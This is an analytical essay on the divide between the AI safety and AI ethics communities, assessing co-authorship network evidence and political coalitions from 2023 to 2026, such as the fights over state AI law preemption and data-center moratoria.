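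Any network has clusters and hubs, so they compared theirs with two random baselines, running each 1,000 times. The first kept every collaboration but assigned the safety and ethics labels at random, so a pattern that also appears there has nothing to do with the labels. The second kept each author's number of co-authors but randomly reassigned who those co-authors were, so a pattern that also appears there results from some people having many more co-authors than others.

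The 83.1% is far above both baselines. The results for chains are much closer to them:

| Share of safety–ethics chains that run through the best-connected authors | Real network | Labels shuffled | Links redrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
| Top 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| Top 5%, after removing the 100 best-connected authors | 81.8% | 77.5% | 44.2% |
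| Top 5%, after removing the 200 best-connected authors | 50.8% | 47.5% | 18.3% |

With random labels, the top 5% still carry 86.4% of the chains. Nearly all of the concentration therefore comes from the shape of the network, in which a few prolific people write with many others, rather than from the division between safety and ethics. The 1.7-point difference is statistically significant but too small to support much of a conclusion.

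Roytburg and Miller's table doesn't support their argument that the connections are fragile because connectivity drops much faster than in the baselines when the best-connected authors are removed. After 200 authors are removed, the share carried by the top 5% is down 37 points in the real network, 39 with shuffled labels and 59 with redrawn links. *What holds AI safety together?*, a study by social science doctoral students of co-authorship in 200 safety papers, found that the safety network itself also depends on a small group of researchers with several affiliations.

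A final measure is the share of researcher pairs within five steps of each other. It is 16.9% for a safety researcher and an ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% when labels are assigned at random. The share is 23.6% for two safety researchers but only 15.0% for two ethics researchers, so an ethics researcher is slightly more likely to be that close to a random safety researcher than to a random colleague in ethics. Within seven steps, the gap between the communities is no longer statistically significant.

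### What the labels hide

The 83.1% figure is the result that holds up against chance, but it depends on how Roytburg and Miller labeled people. According to their table, 51% of authors with two or more papers are mixed, meaning that their papers contain keywords from both lists, while 27% are purely safety and 22% purely ethics. Since about half of these authors have touched both subjects, the field doesn't seem to be divided into two completely separate groups.

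The 83.1% figure does not count those mixed authors as a separate group. Roytburg and Miller report that 73.5% of safety researchers' links and 68.2% of ethics researchers' links stay inside the community. These figures give exactly 83.1% for the whole network if each person in every link is counted as either safety or ethics. So the calculation either leaves out the mixed authors or assigns them to the side they lean toward. If it leaves them out, it omits many of the people who cooperated, since everyone who writes a joint paper using both vocabularies counts as mixed. If it assigns them to a side, many of the researchers whom the paper describes as "exclusively focused" on safety or ethics are actually mixed.

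The way authors are labeled also accounts for some of the measured collaboration within communities. Two people who have only written with each other have the same papers, so they always get the same label. Shuffling labels among authors removes this link, which makes the chance baseline too low. A fairer baseline would shuffle the papers' labels and then recompute the authors' labels. The tendency to collaborate within a community would probably still appear, but it would look smaller.

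The keywords are also imprecise. "Testing," "validation" and "explainability" count as safety, while "copyright" and "facial recognition" count as ethics. A paper on how to explain a rejected loan can therefore be labelled pure safety research, and a study that tests hiring software for racial bias can be labelled mixed because it uses the word "testing". In a trial on 225 papers that Roytburg and Miller had sorted by hand, the safety keywords picked out 41.3% of the papers that didn't belong, and the ethics keywords picked out 56%. The language model was meant to remove such mistakes, and it agreed with human readers on which papers to keep more than 90% of the time, but the labels still came from the keywords. These errors can understate or exaggerate a real division, so the true figure could be higher or lower than 83.1%.

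Even an exact measure of how often the two fields work together would be weak evidence about co-option. Roytburg and Miller combine six years of papers into one network, so their study can't show whether researchers stopped working together after the pause letter and the extinction statement. Many of the researchers in the network are engineers who may never have followed the quarrel, and the study leaves out preprints, where much safety research appears. Roytburg and Miller think the barriers are "more social and institutional than they are intellectual" because the two fields' themes overlap, but researchers can share a theme and still disagree deeply about it.

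### Evidence on trust

A good test would be to ask researchers whether they had turned down joint work, and why. Bristow and colleagues come closest to claiming an effect, writing that the perceived conflict influences how far people working on AI "are able to trust each other and collaborate". But they withheld the reference for this, along with several others, to protect the people involved, so nobody else can check whether those people complained of co-option, insults or something else.

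Published papers contain little open hostility. In a later revision of their study, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had a language model score 3,536 safety and ethics papers on how directly each engages with the other field and how much it combines the two. They classed 95.4% as disengaged. Of the remaining 163 papers, 72 only place the two fields' concerns side by side, 59 build something that draws on both, and 32 attack the other field's framing. As a check, the two researchers scored 272 papers themselves. Their agreement with the model was only moderate until they read its reasons and changed some of their own scores, so the counts for the small categories are approximate.

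Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to attack the other field, accounting for 26 of the 32 cases. That fits Häggström's impression of which side tells the other to be quiet. But Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's examples of such attacks are the familiar arguments about hype and distraction, not complaints of co-option. People who feel exploited may also not say so in a conference paper. They may instead stop citing the other side, and 75% of the ethics papers never refer to safety research, while 60% of the safety papers never refer to ethics.

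One finding resembles co-option more closely. Papers that engage with the other field, or try to combine the two, are more likely than disengaged papers to discuss discrimination as a risk (42% to 50%, against 35%), but less likely to offer methods for making systems fairer (18% to 25%, against 30%). This does not prove co-option, because the pattern appears in all three groups, including the attacking papers, most of which come from the ethics side. The individual differences are also not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

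For *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers and interviewed 17, recruiting mainly through the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI). The study was about research with human participants and was not designed to measure trust, but interviewees did talk about the divide. Bo and colleagues conclude that the barrier is access to people and knowledge more than disagreement about what matters. One interviewee, who works on normative questions, said it was hard to connect experts in human-centered AI with the people who want their help.

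The survey gives some support to this. Technical researchers, social scientists and governance researchers gave similar ratings to the severity of four risks, and the group as a whole rated both human extinction and biased decisions as high. If that held generally, disagreement about extinction would be a poor explanation for the separation between safety and ethics. But it may not, because people who attend a conference meant to unite the two fields are the least likely to refuse cooperation, and the sample would miss anyone who stayed away because they felt used.

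The best-known public refusals, such as the *Stochastic Parrots* authors' rejection of the pause letter, concern statements and labels, not joint studies. Chen's advice not to join the banner of "AI safety" is the clearest recommendation to keep a distance for a reason close to co-option. The advice is evidence that the worry exists, but not of how many researchers acted on it.

### Other reasons for not working together

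Discipline is probably the most important barrier to cooperation. Bo and colleagues found that technical researchers collaborate across disciplines less than any other group they compared, which would keep many of them from working with ethics researchers in sociology or law even without disputes about AI. *Measuring the Machine*, Johnson's 2026 University of Sydney thesis, treats disputes among researchers on responsible AI as a debate between functionalists and constructivists. Functionalist tests treat a model as an isolated predictor, whereas Johnson thinks an evaluation has to include the people and institutions around it. Two researchers who disagree about that will find it hard to design an experiment together, even if they get along.

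Studies with human participants can also cost far more than computational ones. One of Bo and colleagues' interviewees had fully planned a human-participant study that would have cost $300,000, but lost the grant. Another estimated that a typical computational paper costs under $1,000, and described a colleague who wanted to return to benchmarks because they give a good result within months. Some advisers had discouraged their students from studying people at all. A safety researcher who leaves interviews with affected workers to others may do so for lack of time and money, and mean no disrespect.

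Funders could have a similar effect. One governance researcher told Bo and colleagues that at IASEAI "the safety groups have money and presence". Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh ask how much particular funding sources encourage confrontation, but leave the question open. Ethics researchers may resent the imbalance without thinking anyone has exploited their cause.

Personal conflict also matters, and both sides contribute to it. Some ethics researchers have claimed that all of the safety community's concerns are rooted in eugenics, according to Bristow and colleagues, and safety researchers have gloated about how much media attention their ideas receive. A safety researcher might decline a joint project because of the eugenics claim alone, whatever she thinks about co-option. More than half of the chains between the communities run through the best-connected 1% of authors, about 46 people, so a falling-out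 among a few of them could do more damage than mild resentment among thousands.

Co-authorship patterns could separate these explanations. If discipline keeps people apart, computer scientists who work on fairness should co-author with safety researchers fairly often, and sociologists should rarely do so. If resentment about co-option keeps them apart, both groups should avoid co-authoring with safety researchers, even more so after spring 2023. Roytburg and Miller's data could partly test this, because the papers are dated.

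Research suffers when people who work on AI safety and people who study present-day harms work separately, whatever the reason. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh quote a finding that methods for reducing toxic output had biased language models against marginalized groups. An engineer who builds a toxicity filter without anyone who studies those groups may remove the groups' own speech along with the abuse aimed at them.

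### Calls to bridge the divide

In a January 2019 article in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh called the division between near-term and long-term concerns a mistake and asked for more attention to the connections between them. The article had little visible effect on how researchers behaved. Gebru's departure from Google followed in 2020, and the quarrel over the pause letter in 2023. Most papers on either side continued to ignore the other field. Later calls for common ground, including one by Bristow and colleagues, cite the article as an early attempt.

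In a 2021 paper, Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas proposed using what the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people support the same policy for different reasons and leave the deeper dispute alone. The Center for AI Safety did roughly this in 2023 when it endorsed proposals from the AI Now Institute, including a liability rule, though it may not have known of the paper. But AI Now's researchers later accused safety organizations of co-opting engineers' vocabulary, so the agreement didn't produce much trust.

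In 2023, at the height of the public argument, Henrik Skaug Sætra and John Danaher called for people to discuss short-term and long-term risks together, and to separate the question of how serious a risk is from the politics of talking about it. That distinction would have helped in the dispute over Coxon's resignation, but three years after their article many critics still responded to claims about danger by calling them marketing.

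Bristow and colleagues' most practical suggestion is that people act as "surprising validators" by saying publicly when they agree with the other side. This takes little effort and could help answer the charge of co-option. An ethics researcher has more reason to believe a safety advocate's concern about bias if the advocate also expresses it to safety colleagues, who won't give her credit for it.

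The proposals from 2025 and 2026 concern research problems more than attitudes. Roytburg and Miller want benchmarks that test both a model's resistance to misuse and its fairness between groups. They also suggest that safety researchers' techniques for inspecting a model's internal workings could help auditors look for bias, and that ethics researchers' ways of involving affected people could help determine which human values a system should follow. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend studying how the safeguards each field favors interfere with one another.

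Some joint work of this kind already exists. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh find that the two fields overlap most directly on values, as when researchers ask whose preferences should be used in a safety technique that trains models on human preferences. Of the 59 papers they class as genuine bridges, 31% deal with moral reasoning, compared with 10% of the disengaged papers. None of the 59 is about making systems robust against attack, the subject of a fifth of the disengaged papers. Thirty-eight of the 59 come from the safety collection and 21 from the ethics collection, so safety researchers do at least their share of the bridging.

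Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh don't think everyone should cooperate. They point out that communities working independently may find things a merged field would miss, and that cooperation could weaken demands for regulation. This should reassure ethics researchers who fear being absorbed into AI safety. It also means a low rate of co-authorship isn't necessarily a failure.

### Joint venues in 2025 and 2026

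The most deliberate attempt to bring the communities together is IASEAI, whose second annual conference took place in 2026. Unlike FAccT and AIES, it has a substantial group of technical safety researchers, along with people from industry, nonprofits and government. In their study, published in its proceedings in July 2026, Roytburg and Miller praise the association but note that its call for papers still tends to sort safety and ethics into separate tracks. They want joint tracks that require technical researchers and social scientists to write together, with reviewers from both sides.

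People with some knowledge of IASEAI told Bo and colleagues that they appreciated a meeting that crosses disciplines but felt it still reflected safety more than ethics. One social scientist said the opportunities for bridging fields "didn't quite work this year". The same person thought researchers shouldn't expect fields to erase their differences, and wanted a structured way to discuss them.

Selznick would have asked who controls the program and the budget. If safety groups controlled both and ethics researchers only gave talks, the ethics researchers' presence would be what he called formal cooptation. A few interviewees' impressions can't establish that. The association could answer the question by publishing who sits on its committees, who pays for the conference and how many of its papers have authors from both communities.

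Bo and colleagues warn of a related danger they call "human-washing". A safety team might add a small user study to a paper to make it look valid, without letting the results change anything. An ethics researcher who joined such a project would be named on the paper but have no influence over the work. Her complaint of co-option would be much better founded than one based on a footnote in an open letter.

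A second shared project is the International AI Safety Report, and researchers disagree about how much it covers the ethics community's concerns. Roytburg and Miller say that it largely neglects bias and fairness, but Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute cited it as evidence that AI systems already discriminate. They may both be right, since a report can acknowledge a harm in one chapter and devote most of its pages to other harms.

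In 2023, Lazar and Nelson advocated "sociotechnical AI safety", which would bring social scientists into safety research. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suspect that this approach has had some influence, because safety papers are about twice as likely as ethics papers to place the two fields' concerns side by side. Most of those papers do no more than that, however, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also find it unclear what the term means in practice.

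## Effects on political alliances

The two communities should find it easier to cooperate in politics than in research, because signing the same letter requires only one demand that both can accept, not agreement on a research method. They have had at least six good opportunities since 2023. Each left a document, so anyone can check who joined and whose demands it included.

### The letter to Rishi Sunak

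On October 30, 2023, more than 100 organizations wrote to Prime Minister Rishi Sunak, calling his upcoming AI safety summit at Bletchley Park "a missed opportunity". The TUC, Britain's federation of trade unions, coordinated the letter with Connected by Data and the Open Rights Group, which campaign on data and digital rights. According to Connected by Data's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (2023), the signers included Amnesty International, Liberty, Privacy International, Mozilla and the AI Now Institute.

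Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded 'missed opportunity'* lists the signers' four complaints: large technology firms dominated the event, it was closed to outsiders, the workers and communities most affected by AI had no part in it, and its agenda put speculative risks ahead of real harms. UNI Global Union, an international union federation, quotes the groups' objection to "speculation about the remote 'existential risks' of 'frontier' AI systems" and their claim that the corporations behind those systems now wanted to shape the rules. Amnesty International (2023) separately warned the summit against "alarmist narratives".

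The groups' letter made the distraction argument and complained about company ties, but it did not allege co-option. They might have accused Sunak of this, since he also mentioned bias that year when he described the work of his new safety institute. But they thought the summit ignored their subject, and it would have been awkward to also accuse him of exploiting it.

A safety group could have supported three of the four complaints. The Future of Life Institute, for example, had objected in its pause letter to "unelected tech leaders" making the decisions, so it had reason to want fewer executives at the summit. But safety advocates who signed would have had to call the danger they worry about most remote and speculative. The organizers probably lost little by including those words, since they weren't seeking safety groups' support. Still, one phrase about extinction was enough to exclude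 people from a letter whose main request, a seat for workers and communities, doesn't depend on how likely extinction is.

### The ban on state AI laws

In May 2025, US House Republicans added a provision to a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. It covered laws on AI systems, AI models and automated decisions, so it threatened rules on biased hiring software as well as rules on dangerous models.

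The campaign group Demand Progress organized the letter *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025). DAIR, Gebru's institute, signed it, as did Data & Society, whose policy director had advised people concerned with AI's real-world harms not to join the banner of "AI safety". Other signatories included unions, civil rights groups and two AI policy organizations, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and Encode AI. The letter didn't use that banner, so Data & Society could cooperate on this point without going against its policy director's advice.

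Most of the text is about present-day harms, including biased healthcare decisions, deepfakes of women and girls, and chatbots that have sexualized conversations with minors. Part of one sentence covers the safety community's subjects, in this case AI that helps with cyberattacks on infrastructure or with making biological weapons. The groups wrote that they would "undoubtedly disagree with each other" about other parts of the budget package but were united on this provision.

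It is debatable whether ARI and Encode AI belong to the safety community. Their statements during the campaign concerned children, artists, consumers and AI-driven harms in general, not extinction. The Future of Life Institute, the Center for AI Safety and PauseAI are not on the May 19 list. The letter is therefore good evidence that ethics groups will work with AI policy groups that have other priorities, and weaker evidence that they will work with people who campaign mainly against extinction.

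ARI and Encode AI also helped organize joint letters. Common Sense Media (2025), which advises parents about media, led a second letter with Encode AI, the children's advocacy group Fairplay and the Young People's Alliance. The letter, from 77 groups, asked Congress to protect state laws, including those on AI companions and whistleblowers. Encode AI and ARI also helped organize a letter from state lawmakers, together with Common Sense Media, Mothers Against Media Addiction and the Transparency Coalition. Its lead signatories were a Republican from South Carolina and a Democrat from South Dakota, according to *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress*.

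The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. In its own account, *Senate Votes Down AI Law Moratorium in Reconciliation Bill* (MacKenzie), ARI takes credit for helping to organize more than 130 advocacy groups and 260 state legislators, and for gathering over 25,000 signatures from voters. Its president, Brad Carson, said the ban failed partly because it threatened so many laws that voters care about, including laws that protect artists, consumers and children online.

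The margin was so large, though, that the vote isn't evidence that any one alliance was necessary. CalMatters (2025) reported that the opponents included the Teamsters union, the NAACP and the National Association of Evangelicals. Public Citizen, a consumer group, also counted 40 state attorneys general among them. The ban might have failed even if no AI group had opposed it.

The campaign, at least, continued after the vote. When members of Congress tried to attach a similar ban to a defense spending bill, more than 250 organizations objected, according to Demand Progress' *250+ Orgs to Congress* (2025). In June 2026, more than 130 groups opposed a bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, which Demand Progress' *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* describes as a federal ban on state regulation of AI. The Young People's Alliance signed both that letter and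 the one in May 2025. It would be more informative to know how many of the groups concerned mainly with catastrophic risk still signed in 2026, when the subject was less new and drew fewer headlines.

Carson's remark comes close to meeting the appeal and gain conditions of the charge, because he credited laws on present-day harms with a victory that also preserved states' power to regulate the most capable models. But this is an ordinary coalition, since ARI spent weeks defending those laws and nobody who works on the harms seems to have lost anything.

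### Two statements about slowing down

The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement asked for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The demand doesn't mention present-day harms, but signers raised them in their own comments. CBS News quotes the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, whose wife, Tasha McCauley, had served on OpenAI's board. He asked whether AI really needs to "groom our kids, turn us all into slop junkies" and earn fortunes from advertising. Tegmark told CBS that the argument had mostly been "the nerds versus the nerds" and that criticism had now become mainstream.

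The Institute may well have gained from signatories like Gordon-Levitt, as it probably did in 2023 from those who worried more about misinformation than extinction. But Gordon-Levitt raised his own worries as a father, under his own name.

An ethics researcher who considers superintelligence a fantasy would have no reason to sign a call to ban it, and signing would imply that she thinks companies could build it. She could decline for that reason alone, without any concern about co-option.

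"Pacing the Frontier", published on July 28, 2026, was different because its signers worked for the companies that would be slowed down. It asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development, should that ever become necessary. All 1,134 people who had signed by that day, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worked at companies building frontier models, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied the list and counted 267 anonymous signatures. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that the total had passed 1,200 by July 29.

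This statement came from company employees, so no ethics nonprofit refused to sign it. The safety side also held back its main argument. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI risk, praised the organizers' judgment. He listed "Not explicitly calling out the full nature or scope of the existential threats" among the moves that made the letter work, although he would have been more explicit himself. The organizers widened their support by saying less about extinction, rather than by borrowing a popular harm such as bias.

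Critics attacked the signers' position rather than their choice of subject. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists the objections: regulatory capture, virtue signaling, naivety about China, and asking Washington to stop work that the industry could stop itself. The Contrarian later added that a slowdown might give some companies more time to raise profits before going public. These objections are about company ties, and independent safety groups could share some of them.

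### The campaign against data centers

The largest AI-related protest movement in the United States in 2026 opposes new data centers. Spotlight PA (2026) reported that more than 800 groups in 49 states were fighting some 1,500 planned projects. It found that people join for different reasons, including light pollution, greenhouse gases and "existential fears about AI". A national halt to construction would restrict computing power for AI, so safety groups that want to slow AI have a reason to join.

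Few existential-risk groups formally joined the campaign for a data center moratorium. The environmental organization Food & Water Watch organized the first national letter, *National Data Center Moratorium Now!* (2025), in December 2025. None of its signers is a group devoted to preventing an AI catastrophe. More than 520 organizations signed a second letter on June 11, 2026. The signers named in Food & Water Watch's *500+ Groups from 47 States Call for Nationwide AI Data Center Moratorium* (2026) and Common Dreams' *Alarmed by 'Rapid, Largely Unregulated Rise' of AI Data Centers* (2026) include no existential-risk group either. They include Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth, Popular Democracy and Honor the Earth.

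Both letters came out of environmental politics, not a quarrel between the two AI communities, and most signers had no connection with AI research. DAIR, Data & Society and the AI Now Institute are not on the December list either. The organizers opened the *National Data Center Moratorium Now!* sign-on form to any nonprofit, union, business or student group.

The letters make demands about power, water, electricity prices and climate, and mention lost jobs and concentrated wealth as further effects of AI. The December version cites a forecast by "an AI executive" that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. Bender might call that forecast hype, but environmental campaigners were willing to use it.

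Campaigners against data centers seldom mention existential-risk groups. In *The data center backlash that's uniting America* (Engelfried, 2026), Seth Gladstone of Food & Water Watch attributes the movement's appeal to electricity bills and water shortages, which "apply to everyone". An essay on strategy in Common Dreams advises the movement to ally with unions, workers who may lose their jobs, and advocates of democracy and tax reform. It doesn't treat people worried about extinction as either possible allies or rivals. Jacobin's *Stop the AI Build-Out, Start the Fight* (2026) calls a moratorium the only leverage available to force democratic control of AI. A safety advocate could share that goal, but the article proposes working-class communities as allies.

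Food & Water Watch's *The New Coalition Taking on Big Tech's AI Data Centers* (2026) lists the eight organizations on the coordinating committee of the new Stop Data Centers Coalition. They work on the environment, public health, consumer rights, Latino communities, media justice and progressive politics. An AI safety group that joined now would be signing on to demands that others had already settled.

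### A safety advocate's reasons for staying out

Andy Masley, a blogger involved in effective altruism who is "very worried" about advanced AI, doesn't support the backlash against data centers. He thinks many popular claims about them are false or misleading. He cites an influential headline about taps running dry, which readers took to be about a data center's normal water use when the story was about its construction. He also believes that people who knew the full costs and benefits would usually choose to let data centers be built, though many campaigners living near them would disagree.

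Masley also doubts that local victories against data centers slow AI much, because companies turned away by one county go to another. He cites an estimate by Arvind Narayanan that a one-year ban in a single state would delay AI progress by about 5 to 10 hours, even if nobody built the blocked centers elsewhere. Companies do the most advanced training at perhaps a dozen sites, and as far as he knows, no local ban has stopped any of them. He concludes that new restrictions would mostly make existing AI slower and more expensive for ordinary people.

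His worry about politics is the distraction argument in reverse, in which safety advocates would lose public attention and regulation. A legislator who has voted for a moratorium may feel that she has dealt with AI, and voters may give her credit for it, so a later bill on dangerous models could look unnecessary.

Masley's main reason is honesty. He thinks safety advocates already make claims that sound wild and can't risk supporting them with statistics they know are wrong, and he says he knows of no AI safety group that does. He still wants good relations with the people who oppose data centers. Masley is a safety advocate who knew that a popular present-day cause would help him recruit and refused to use it. This is only one person's account of himself and his friends, but it is the opposite of what critics who allege co-option would predict.

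He makes one exception. A national moratorium with strict export controls might, he thinks, be good policy, because companies couldn't simply move.

### The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a bill very close to Masley's exception. It would halt construction and upgrading of AI data centers nationwide and ban exports of AI computing hardware to countries without comparable laws. The March 2026 announcement from Sanders's Senate office, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, described the bill as a pause "to ensure the safety of humanity". Ocasio-Cortez's examples in the same announcement were surveillance of Americans by immigration agents, sexual deepfakes and rising electric bills.

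The opening findings of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) rely heavily on the safety community and the industry. They quote Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI will "wipe us out", a long passage from the 2023 pause letter, and the demand of the 2025 superintelligence statement. The other people quoted are executives, many of them introduced with their net worth. The findings mention no ethics researchers. Gebru, Bender and Buolamwini have published on surveillance, bias or environmental harm for years, but the drafters chose to quote Larry Ellison, Oracle's cofounder, for the warning about an AI surveillance state.

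The conditions are more evenly divided. Construction could resume only after Congress had passed laws that do all of the following:

- require federal approval of AI products before release, so that they don't threaten working families, privacy, civil rights or "the future of humanity";
- prevent AI from displacing workers and share the industry's wealth with the public;
- keep new data centers from raising electricity bills or harming the environment, and let affected communities reject them;
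- deny the centers subsidies and require union jobs.

The moratorium would also stay in force until one of those laws expressly ended it. Congress couldn't let building resume after satisfying only the people worried about extinction, or only the rest. A later Congress could repeal the whole measure, but the drafting makes it harder for one partner to get what it wants and leave the alliance.

The references to extinction then became less prominent. In June, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's House office, repeated the list of threats that approval should prevent but replaced "the future of humanity" with "long-term economic and social stability". She still referred to the "existential harm AI poses to our society", which doesn't necessarily mean extinction. Someone in her office may have preferred a more modest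 phrase. LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) shows that the House referred the bill to the Energy and Commerce and Foreign Affairs committees on June 24, the day she introduced it.

AI ethics and labor groups have backed the bill despite its sources. The AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* presents it as a "strong example", although AI Now researchers had accused safety organizations of co-opting engineers' terms. The American Association of University Professors followed the nurses' union in endorsing the bill, describing it as a way to protect "local communities and humanity".

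The four conditions can also be used to test the reverse charge, that Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez co-opt extinction risk. They appealed to extinction in support of a bill whose requirements are mostly about jobs, prices and the environment, and the appeal may have won them attention. It is harder to show that they give extinction low priority, because approval before release is a serious remedy and The Contrarian reports that Sanders visited Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute earlier in 2026. The harm would be the one that concerns Masley, that moratoria crowd out regulation of dangerous models, but this bill contains such regulation.

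### The campaigns compared

| Campaign | Who joined | Whose demands reached the text | Who stayed out, and the reason | Co-option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter to Sunak, October 2023 | Unions, rights groups, AI Now Institute | Ethics side and unions | Wording left safety advocates little room to sign | No appeal by a safety group |
| State AI laws, 2025 | DAIR, Data & Society, unions, children's groups, ARI, Encode AI | Both, mostly present-day harms | Best-known existential-risk groups absent from the May 19 letter; no stated reason there | Appeal and probable gain; no sign of low priority or cost |
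| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Future of Life Institute, Hinton, Bengio, public figures | Safety side | Critics who doubt superintelligence had nothing to gain | Harms came from signers' own comments |
| Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | AI company employees | Safety side, with extinction played down | Employees only; critics cited company interests | No appeal apparent in its main request |
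| Data-center letters, 2025 and 2026 | Environmental, community and progressive groups | Environmental groups, some concern for jobs | No existential-risk group in December; Masley cites false statistics and small effect | No appeal by a safety group |
| Data-center bill, 2026 | Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez, AI Now Institute, unions | Both, plus environment and labor | Masley's objection to local bans may not apply | Reversed: appeal to extinction, no clear low priority or cost |

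People on the ethics side who refused to join these campaigns gave distraction, company ties and disagreement about whether the danger is real as their reasons, and none cited co-option. The same reasons came up after the Hugging Face attack and Coxon's resignation in 2026. The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* criticizes progressives who dismissed both as marketing while Washington was seriously discussing regulation. It cites the computer scientist Cal Newport's phrase "doom trolling", and Gebru, who compared one account of the attack to the Cookie Monster. People who think the danger is imaginary have a reason to refuse an alliance against it even if they don't feel exploited.

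Some people do suspect AI safety advocates of opportunism. Masley recalls a panelist who asked whether effective altruists were "just hopping on the AI bandwagon". The question hurt Masley because he had worried about AI since 2016. But the panelist suspected them of following a trend, not of using victims of bias.

Public reasons may also differ from private ones. An organization writing to a prime minister will choose an argument that might persuade him, and he has no interest in a complaint that other campaigners are using its issue. People are also likely to complain of co-option only after they have worked with a partner and seen how it behaves, whereas a refusal comes before any joint work. Most refusals leave no document, so an ethics group that deleted an invitation would simply be missing from the table.

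### How little six campaigns can prove

The table can't show why one alliance worked and another did not, because there are six cases and at least as many explanations, and almost any of them will fit. The state-law campaign united the most people, but it differed from the others in several ways at once. It had a single opponent, a deadline and a purely negative demand, it began two years after the worst of the quarrel, and ethics and policy groups organized it together.

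The groups were opposing a ban, which alone could account for most of the difference. They only had to agree that the ban was bad. To pass a law, they would have had to agree on its contents, and the two communities' demands might have conflicted. The state-law coalition has not yet had to reach that kind of agreement.

The selection of cases also favors visible cooperation, because an alliance that broke up over its first draft never published a letter. Researchers could get better evidence by collecting the invitations and refusals for many letters and bills, then comparing groups that had previously accused safety advocates of exploiting their work with similar groups that had not. If the accusers refused more often even when the demand suited them, that would be fair evidence that the charge affects alliances.

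### Terms that went with cooperation

The campaigns still help in working out the terms of a fair alliance, since each shows what happens when a term is present or missing. The cases only illustrate the terms below, which are reasonable on their own merits.

Partners should write their letters together. ARI, Encode AI and the children's groups organized the lawmakers' letter jointly, while the Future of Life Institute showed outsiders the pause letter only when it asked them to sign. Joint drafting would have let a safety group remove the word "remote" from the letter to Sunak, and might have let Gebru add data workers to the pause letter. But joint drafting takes time, which campaigners often lack.

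A joint statement should also leave disagreements unresolved. The opponents of the state-law ban admitted in writing that they differed on other matters, so no signer had to pretend to share another's priorities. Stix and Maas recommended this kind of agreement. The admission takes one sentence and also helps defend against the complaint that a partner was insincere, because nobody claimed to rank the issues equally.

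Credit matters most to people who have been denied it before. Carson gave credit by naming the laws on children and artists that helped defeat the ban. The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill would have been a better model if its findings had cited a surveillance researcher instead of a billionaire who looks forward to surveillance. A campaign that uses someone's research could ask the researcher to testify, which would let them explain what the research doesn't support.

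These campaigns offer less evidence about money than about any other term of the alliance, since a sign-on letter lists who agreed but not who paid for the staff time. Safety groups often have more money than their partners. If they fund a joint campaign, the partners should know the amount, and the funding shouldn't depend on the partners' silence about the safety group's other positions. A seat on the committee that sets the demands would help a small ethics group more than a grant to publicize them. Likewise, a safety group that joins the movement against data centers shouldn't expect to change the agenda if it contributes only its name.

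Partners should not repeat claims they believe are false, even popular ones that serve a good cause. Masley's objection to the water statistics is a reason for safety groups to support the parts of a data-center campaign they believe in, such as community consent or a national halt, and to say openly which arguments they reject.

The hardest term of these alliances to keep is continuing to support a partner after getting what one wanted. The repeated letters against bans on state laws suggest that some groups do this, and the conditions in the data-center bill are an attempt to write it into law. A real test would come if Congress offered strict federal rules for the most powerful models in exchange for canceling every state law on biased hiring software. A safety group that had stood beside civil rights organizations in 2025 could accept, and would probably believe that it was saving lives.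 But it would also have used its partners to gain a place in the negotiations and then traded away their laws, which is as close to co-option as any of these alliances could come.
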